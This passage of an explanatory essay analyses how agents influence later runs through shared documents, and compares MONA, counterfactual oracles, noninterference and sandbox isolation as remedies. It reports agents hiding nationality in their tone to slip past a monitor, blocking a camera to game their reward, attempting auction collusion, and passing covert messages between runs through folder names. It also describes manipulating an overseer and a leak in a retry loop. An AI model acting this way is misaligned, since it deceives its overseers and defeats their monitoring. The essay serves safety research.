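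The same idea could recover some of the documentation that a path-specific objective gives up. Suppose an engineer hides run 1's note from everyone on a random one day in ten and, only on those days, automatically tests whether the note names the right cause. Training gives run 1 a bonus if the note passes, but never gives it credit for run 2's reward. Writing an accurate note then increases run 1's average training reward if the bonus is greater than 10 points, since run 1 loses one point every day by writing and can earn the bonus on only one day in ten. Run 2 goes without the note on the hidden days, so the average total is 18.4, compared with 19 if run 2 always has the note and 14 if nobody writes one. A note about how to fool run 2's check would earn no bonus.

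This works only for notes whose accuracy somebody can test without using them, and run 1 must not be able to affect the test. In a shared scoring workspace like SWE-bench Pro's, a hidden note could still influence its own grade. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a scoring system that the oracle can't manipulate. A participant in the online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* asks how anyone would secure such a system against a superintelligence.

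Having several writers causes a further problem. If people respond to an erased answer by putting the same question to a second oracle, the first oracle can anticipate this, and its best answer then describes a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, which may be self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking again after an erasure. Agents that share a document would need the same precaution. If two agents write about the same fault and the engineer hides their notes on different days, each agent is graded in a world that the other's note has influenced. Hiding both notes on the same days avoids this. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a counterfactual oracle's safety depends partly on such interactions, on which counterfactual the designers choose, and on how the model represents it internally.

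### Approval in place of later rewards

MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues introduced in 2025, cuts by time instead of by file. Its full name is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step t to maximize

r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T).

MONA drops every later term and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

r(t) + approval(t).

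The overseer can look far ahead, but training uses only the overseer's predictions of later events, not the events themselves. In the corresponding causal influence diagram, the agent has an instrumental control incentive only on the current state, the current reward and the approval. Because the training objective excludes all later rewards, the designer doesn't need to know which files connect one step to the next.

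Besides the programming task in which an agent wrote easy tests for itself, Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA on loan applications. In the first step, a language model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality. In the second, it saw only the rewritten text and accepted or rejected the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

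Like the note, the rewritten application carries influence from one stage to a later one. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant favourably and raised doubts about an English applicant with identical figures. Its decisions scored higher than anyone could score without knowing nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the original applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

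*MONA three month later* reports an experiment in which the monitor's penalty was accidentally reversed, so training rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid it. The method's developers suspect that earlier safety training had made the model unwilling to mention nationality openly, which made tone the easier way to convey it. If so, agents may hide information in shared text even when nobody penalizes them for stating it openly.

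The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in for extra reward. With MONA, it pushed in a single box and left the camera alone. In a later experiment, training started from a policy that already blocked the camera, and MONA removed that behavior.

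These tests all involve one agent coordinating with its own later steps. A fourth environment had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher spending limit in exactly half of them. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent it. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including hiding their limits in their opening bids, but settled into competitive bidding under both methods. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether MONA prevents cooperation between agents. The researchers think their training set-up was at fault.

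The tested models are old, and the published follow-up is small. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, first checked the original result using the developers' released data. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes. The MONA agent never did, and it behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best of these runs, the agent never exploited the camera but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. These were mostly single runs of up to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that fails at most of what it tries has little opportunity to cheat, as Heath points out, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The low success rate does show how much MONA relies on the overseer.

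### When approval depends on results

MONA can recover useful documentation if the overseer approves of it. The table shows the score that run 1 receives for each choice.

| What training gives run 1 | Writing | Not writing | Run 1's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards, with the document cut out | 13 | 14 | No note |
| Its own reward, no approval | 9 | 10 | No note |
| Its own reward, plus 2 for a note that looks useful | 11 | 10 | Note |
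| Its own reward, plus run 2's measured reward as approval | 19 | 14 | Note |

The last two rows lead to the same choice for a helpful note but to different choices for a note about fooling the check. An overseer who reads and understands a note about fooling the check can refuse to approve it. Run 2's measured reward is 10 with either note, so setting approval equal to that reward reopens the path that MONA had cut.

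Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the approval for an action equals the reward that an ideal policy would earn afterwards, MONA produces a policy that is optimal over the whole episode. They present the result as evidence that a short-sighted agent can still be highly capable. The result also means that approval that forecasts reward accurately enough will restore the aims that the cut was supposed to remove, including any that exploit a faulty reward.

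An experiment with the loan applications confirms that this can happen. Instead of asking an overseer about each rewritten application, the researchers passed it to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and used the resulting reward as approval. The agent learned to put nationality back into the tone of the summary because this changed the frozen copy's decisions. Freezing the later stage prevented the two stages from learning together, but the first stage could still learn to influence the second.

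Farquhar and colleagues rank kinds of approval by how far they depend on results. In the safest and most restrictive kind, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves of whatever would help. Farquhar and colleagues usually prefer that the overseer judge whether an action looks useful, without seeing what the agent does next. A prediction market is riskier, since traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high reward without telling anyone why. Approval depends most on results when the overseer waits for the real outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. In a later update, Farquhar and colleagues stress that the overseer must not use a highly accurate simulation of the future.

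A team that grades run 1's note by run 2's success would therefore be at the unsafe end, even if it called the grade "approval". Having a reviewer judge the note before run 2 starts is safer but slower, and the reviewer will reject notes whose value only becomes clear in use.

An agent can also manipulate its overseer within a single step. MONA does not prevent an agent from winning approval with a misleading note, since that takes only one action. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that plans a novel full of propaganda in favour of AI. An overseer who reads the propaganda may come to believe it and approve, but one who doesn't read it can't judge what the novel will do. If an overseer who can't judge a plan refuses approval by default, the agent can only do things whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain.

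### Indifferent agents can still do damage

An agent that has no reason to change a document may change it anyway. Suppose a colleague's helpful note is already in the document, and run 1 can save itself half a point of effort by clearing out the whole folder instead of sorting it. With the document cut out of the objective, the calculation assumes that the colleague's note survives in either case:

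| | Run 1's reward | Run 2's reward as calculated | Run 2's actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the folder | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Clear the folder | 10.5 | 10 | 4 |

Run 1 clears the folder because training scores clearing at 20.5 and keeping the note at 20, but clearing lowers the actual total from 20 to 14.5. Training gives run 1 no incentive to remove the note for its own sake, and no reason to spend effort keeping it. If training counted run 2's actual reward, run 1 would keep the note.

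Krueger and colleagues also distinguish between removing an incentive for a behaviour and prohibiting the behaviour, and they often prefer removing the incentive. A recommender with an incentive to keep people's preferences fixed might stop them from changing their minds for good reasons, whereas an indifferent one would not try to. But indifference does not protect the delicate state, so any protection has to come from something else.

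Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call state stable if an agent that isn't trying to affect it is unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. A path-specific objective is safe only if the delicate state is stable as well as manipulable. Users' interests in the recommender experiment were not stable, since even random recommendations changed them. A single harmful accident shows that state is unstable, but the researchers know of no way to prove that it is stable.

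A document with a full version history is more stable than a folder that any cleanup command can erase, because somebody can restore what an indifferent agent deletes. Penalizing the agent for deleting other people's notes would also protect the notes. But like any penalty on an impact, it would give the agent a reason to control the document, and removing the path from the training objective was meant to eliminate that reason.

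### Routes around the cut

A path-specific objective blocks only the paths that the designer has marked. Suppose the designer marks the shared document, but run 1 can put the same information in a comment in the program's code. Writing the comment takes longer and lowers run 1's own reward by two points, to 8. Run 2 reads the comment and earns 10, all of which counts because the code is not marked. Writing the comment therefore scores 18, against 14 for writing nothing. Run 1 still influences run 2, but now through a place where reviewers are less likely to look.

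MONA avoids this problem by dropping later rewards whichever path they come through, but its protection depends on the size of a step. If a step is a whole run, an agent can still benefit from posting a request if the reply arrives before the run ends. If a step is a single tool call, the reply's benefit arrives in a later step and the agent gets no credit for asking. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but a step must also be too short for the agent to do serious damage within it. Longer horizons generally make agents more capable and give them more room to cheat, though not consistently. In one small example, an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 and one looking two steps ahead earns −91.

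Even a perfect cut changes only what training rewards, and *Open Problems with Myopia* explains how an agent that cares only about its current episode might still help later ones. It imagines a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes 10 points from the agent in the next episode. The agent may believe that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does, so that if it presses the button, its predecessor probably pressed it too. It then compares −9 for pressing with 0 for refraining, and refrains. In the series of notes, an agent that reasons this way compares 9 for writing the note with 4 for not writing it, and writes it, although its own note can never reach it.

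How likely this is depends on the training. One commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* expects policy-gradient training to teach reward-seeking agents not to cooperate in such situations, as long as they meet similar ones during training, but thinks selecting among whole policies might teach them to cooperate. That agrees with the calculations for the note, where a plain policy gradient discouraged writing and comparing whole models favoured it. A designer who removes the document from each run's reward would therefore also have to remove it from the scores used to choose between models.

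## Removing a path from the environment

Designers can also cut a causal path in the environment by stopping state from passing between runs. Run 2 then earns 4 whether or not run 1 wrote the note. Even if training counts both rewards, leaving the note out earns more, with a total of 14 instead of 13. A path-specific objective would calculate the same two totals, but here the runs actually earn them.

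Cutting a path this way works under any training rule, and it also stops agents that habitually help later runs. It can protect other people's work. If run 1 clears a private copy of the folder to save effort, it earns 10.5, but a colleague's note remains in the original folder, where run 2 reads it and earns 10. Isolation doesn't remove an agent's motive to help later runs, though. If training pools the rewards, an agent that finds a way around the isolation still gains five points by passing on the note.

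### Noninterference

The formal standard for isolation comes from computer security. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, call one group of users noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does with certain commands changes what the second group sees. To test this, take any sequence of commands, delete the first group's, and run the rest from the same starting state. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, calls the deletion a purge. If w is the sequence, the requirement is

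what the second group sees after w = what it sees after purge(w), for every w.

For example, suppose a file doesn't exist at the start and one group's commands must not interfere with a certain user. That user will always be told that the file doesn't exist, even after the group has created it.

The requirement covers every possible sequence, so it is stricter than comparing one actual run with inaction. Run 1 may happen to write nothing, which leaves its footprint empty even though the path to run 2 still exists.

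Goguen and Meseguer's machines are deterministic, whereas two repeats of an agent's run usually differ. For agents, the comparison has to be between probability distributions. Let O2 be everything that run 2 observes. Noninterference then requires

P(O2 | run 1 follows policy π) = P(O2 | run 1 follows policy π′)

for every pair of policies π and π′.

Comparing only the possible outcomes would miss some leaks. In *Approximate Non-Interference*, Di Pierro, Hankin and Wiklicky describe a program that sets a public value to 0 or 1, partly at random. The value is 0 three quarters of the time if a secret number is even, and one quarter of the time if it is odd. Both values are possible in both cases, but somebody who runs the program repeatedly can work out whether the secret is even.

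The order of events can also leak information. In an example from *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019), several threads take turns at random and write to a public variable. A secret determines how long each thread has to work. The thread with the most work is likely to finish last, so the final value of the variable gives a hint about the secret. O2 therefore has to include the whole sequence of observations. If run 1 leaves a software package in a cache and this speeds up run 2's download, run 2 has observed something about run 1.

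For questions about reward, O2 must also include whatever the scoring program reads. Otherwise, two attempts at a SWE-bench Pro task could pass the test even if one overwrites the other's scoring material.

### What a small leak is worth

Di Pierro and colleagues argue that real systems hardly ever achieve absolute noninterference. They propose accepting two behaviours as close enough if the difference between them is below a threshold ε. A convenient measure of the difference is the total variation distance. If P and Q are the distributions of O2 under two policies for run 1, it is

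TV(P, Q) = ½ × sum over o of | P(o) − Q(o) |,

which equals the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. In the example with the secret number, it is 1/2.

A limit on this distance also limits what run 1 can do to run 2's reward. If the distance is at most ε, we can pair the two worlds so that run 2 observes the same thing in at least a share 1 − ε of cases. In those cases its expected reward is the same. In the rest, rewards between 0 and 10 can differ by at most 10. So

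| E[R2 | π] − E[R2 | π′] | ≤ 10ε.

In the earlier example, the note survived with probability 0.9 and run 2 read it with probability 0.5, so the distance is 0.45 and the limit is 4.5 points. The actual gain was about 2.2 points because run 2 sometimes ignored the note and because the note was worth 6 points, not 10.

With ε = 0.01, run 1 can shift run 2's expected reward by at most 0.1 points, so writing a note to run 2 isn't worthwhile if it takes time that could have earned one point. But if 1,000 later runs each have the same leak, the shifts can add up to 100 points. An outer loop that compares models by their total rewards could then favour a model that exploits the leak. To keep the total shift below one point, ε has to be below 0.0001.

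The threshold must hold for the worst that run 1 could do. An engineer who measures how often ordinary runs leak will underestimate how often an agent leaks when it is looking for a way to do so.

Small leaks can also be hard to detect. If something appears in run 2 only because of a leak, and does so in 1% of cases, 300 repeats have a 95% chance of showing it at least once. If a leak raises the probability of a common event from 50% to 51%, detecting the change at two standard errors takes about 20,000 repeats in each world.

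Proof can replace some of this testing. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines a small programming language for agents that labels every value with its source, and proves a version of noninterference for every program in the language. Under this version, hidden data can affect only whether a program finishes. The distance is then at most the average of the two worlds' probabilities of not finishing, so if a program fails to finish 1% of the time in both, ε is at most 0.01.

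Repetition can make even this kind of leak serious. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL, an earlier system for protecting agents from malicious text, ran inside a retry loop that its tracking did not cover. Each attempt revealed only whether the security policy had blocked it, but an attacker could recover an entire secret one bit at a time by repeating attempts.

### Resets, snapshots, private copies and networks

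Engineers have several practical ways to isolate runs, and each leaves some paths open.

| Method | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reset after each run | Files, databases and caches that the reset restores | Runs that overlap, and state outside the reset, such as public web pages |
| Start every run from one snapshot | Everything that earlier runs wrote after the snapshot | Whatever the snapshot already contained, and any live service |
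| Private copy, merged after review | Changes that the reviewer rejects | Changes that the reviewer accepts |
| Separate networks | Direct transfers between running containers | Shared storage, and any service that both runs can reach |

A reset happens only after a run has ended, so it can't separate two runs that use the same folder at the same time. Giving each run its own copy of a snapshot solves that problem, but then the date of the snapshot matters. Suppose an engineer makes a new snapshot of the live system every Sunday. If run 1 writes its note to the live system on Monday, no run reads it that week but every run can read it the week after, so the boundary lies between weeks rather than between runs.

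An agent's private copy can become outdated while it works. For example, a colleague might pay a customer's refund in the live database while the agent's copy still shows it as unpaid, so the agent records a payment too. If the merge simply adds the agent's new rows, the customer gets two refunds. Somebody has to compare the agent's changes with the current state of the database as well as with the copy the agent started from.

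Separate networks would have closed the direct path that Wu and colleagues found between two containers, but they don't help if both containers rely on a common service, such as OpenAI's package store. Many runs used the same login for that store. After the first message board, OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs and restricted agents' requests, but agents built the second board by writing messages in folder names instead of files. Agents may be able to pass messages through any property of a shared service that one run can change and another can see.

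None of these methods stops influence through the model's parameters, which training may update between runs.

### The sealed room

The strictest design, Cohen and colleagues' sealed room, is still theoretical. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode. The door opens only after the computer has filled in any remaining steps with a reward of zero and an empty observation. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

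The proposed room is a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete layers. A metal cage blocks radio signals. The computer sits in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but cannot reach the hardware. If pressure rises in either vacuum during an episode, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Cohen and colleagues think a large company could afford such a room. They argue only that the room would keep the information escaping during an episode below a chosen number of bits.

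The room does not isolate one episode from the next, because an operator can read the agent's answer, leave, act on it and come back. The agent also learns from the full history of earlier episodes. In the note example, an operator who learns the cause of the fault during run 1 could write it down outside, and run 2 would earn 10, but run 1's reward would already be fixed.

The design must also exclude later episodes' rewards from the training objective, because the change to the environment, the door, protects only the current episode's reward. If the agent also counted later rewards, it could gain by influencing what the operator did between episodes.

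The agent must also believe that its reward is final. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that is unsure whether its true reward is the number the operator entered or the number stored in the computer's memory. Until somebody tampers with the memory, both beliefs fit everything the agent has seen. Under the second belief, the agent has a reason to trick the operator into starting a process that changes the stored number after the door opens. They conclude that a reassuring causal influence diagram does not by itself guarantee reassuring behaviour.

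Their solution is to make the agent favour world models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model in which the outside world affects the current rewards has to keep track of that world as well as the room, which should take more memory. They prove that if this assumption holds and the preference is strong enough, the agent will probably settle on a harmless model eventually. The proof doesn't establish how long this takes, and the algorithm needs far too much computing power to run.

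An engineer with ordinary servers can still use part of the design by finalizing run 1's score before anyone merges its changes and storing the score where no agent can edit it.

### Isolation in current practice

Benchmarks with invented data can isolate episodes fairly thoroughly. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 24 tasks, such as booking a train and matching invoices, in 1,080 episodes. Each episode runs in its own process, with a new environment and an empty temporary workspace that the software deletes afterwards. Agents can use only the tools for their task, so they have no terminal, web browser, network access or persistent memory. Episodes run one at a time on each device. The server may keep the model loaded between episodes, but it keeps nothing from the conversation.

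The benchmark also includes a test that closely resembles noninterference. In some tasks, an operation such as a booking returns an ambiguous reply, and the agent has to find out whether it took effect. Each of these tasks has two versions, one where the operation took effect and one where it didn't. The agent must not be able to tell them apart before it checks, so Zhu and colleagues compare everything it could observe up to that point and require an exact match. They excluded clues such as an identifier that exists in only one version or a reply of a different length. An engineer could test for a path between two runs in the same way, by varying what run 1 does and comparing everything run 2 observes.

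Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this control has a drawback. An agent that books trains through a special tool has not shown that it can use a real website.

Isolation is harder for agents that learn on real devices. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) train agents to operate apps on Android phones hosted in the cloud. A complete reset takes several minutes, so their system only returns the phone to its home screen after each episode, and files and clipboard contents may carry over. At five minutes each, complete resets for 100,000 episodes would take more than 8,000 hours of phone time.

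Some changes also survive any reset. Resetting a phone, for example, doesn't delete a post on social media. Beechey and colleagues treat leftover state as useful, because an agent that learns with it should cope better with ordinary phones. They still reset the phones completely from time to time, because accumulated changes could make some tasks trivial, such as creating a file that already exists.

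The agent is also responsible for cleaning up. Each task can have a setup phase, a main phase and a teardown phase, and in teardown the agent might delete a file it created. The agent must complete each phase before starting the next, and if it runs out of steps, a new task begins. An agent that fails in the main phase may therefore never reach teardown, leaving the least predictable changes in place.

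OpenAI announced stricter isolation after its incidents. It now requires high-risk code from models to run in virtual machines, which separate the code from the underlying computer more strongly than ordinary containers do. Two independent layers of controls restrict each machine's network access, which reduces the chance that one undiscovered flaw opens a path. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these machines can still reach. This matters most for influence between runs, since agents built the message boards inside a permitted service. The announcement describes work in progress and gives no measured rate of leaks between runs.

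### Agents that have to change shared state

An agent that updates a customer database cannot be isolated from it, because on its next run the agent needs to see that a refund has been paid. Aircraft designers faced a similar problem when they began putting programs for several functions on one computer. In *A Model of Cooperative Noninterference for Integrated Modular Avionics*, Di Vito (1999) points out that these programs routinely cooperate, so designers can't separate them completely. Di Vito instead aims to show that the programs don't interfere with each other unintentionally.

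Controls on the flow of information can also make an agent less useful, though how much less depends partly on the design. Garby and colleagues compared agents on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data agents read. One agent, CaMeL, did half as well with its policy checks on as with them off. Garby and colleagues' own agent, with its protections always on, did about as well as CaMeL without the checks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

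A reviewed merge is a compromise for work that has to persist. Rushby provides a formal model for it, in which information may pass from one party to another only through a trusted intermediary. In one example, Top Secret material may reach the Confidential level through an office that downgrades documents, but never directly. In the note example, run 1 may influence run 2 only through the reviewer.

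To check this, the engineer deletes from the record every action by run 1 that has no later action by the reviewer, and confirms that run 2 would still observe the same things. The check shows that nothing bypassed the reviewer, but not that the reviewer made good decisions. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it would pass. Rushby treats what the intermediary should do as a separate problem.

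Review is easier when the reviewer can approve only a narrow range of things. Garby and colleagues' language has an explicit command, "endorse", that marks untrusted data as trusted, so an auditor can find every place where a program makes such an exception. In their example, an agent reads an email and chooses a category for its reply from a short fixed list. If run 1 could pass on only one of eight fault categories, it could send at most three bits. That is too little to explain how to fool an automatic check, but also too little to explain the fault.

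With free text, the benefit of review depends on how well the reviewer tells good notes from bad ones. Suppose training counts both rewards, and the reviewer accepts 90% of helpful notes but only 10% of notes about fooling run 2's check. Writing a helpful note then earns an average total of 18.4, and writing one about fooling the check earns 13.6. Writing nothing earns 14, so training encourages only the helpful note.

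This depends on the reviewer accepting fewer than one in six of the bad notes. The reviewer is now a mediator, so an agent that learns to make a bad note look helpful can push the acceptance rate above that threshold. The threshold also falls as more runs read the document. If 100 later runs read it and training counts all their rewards, a bad note is worth writing if the reviewer accepts more than one in 600.
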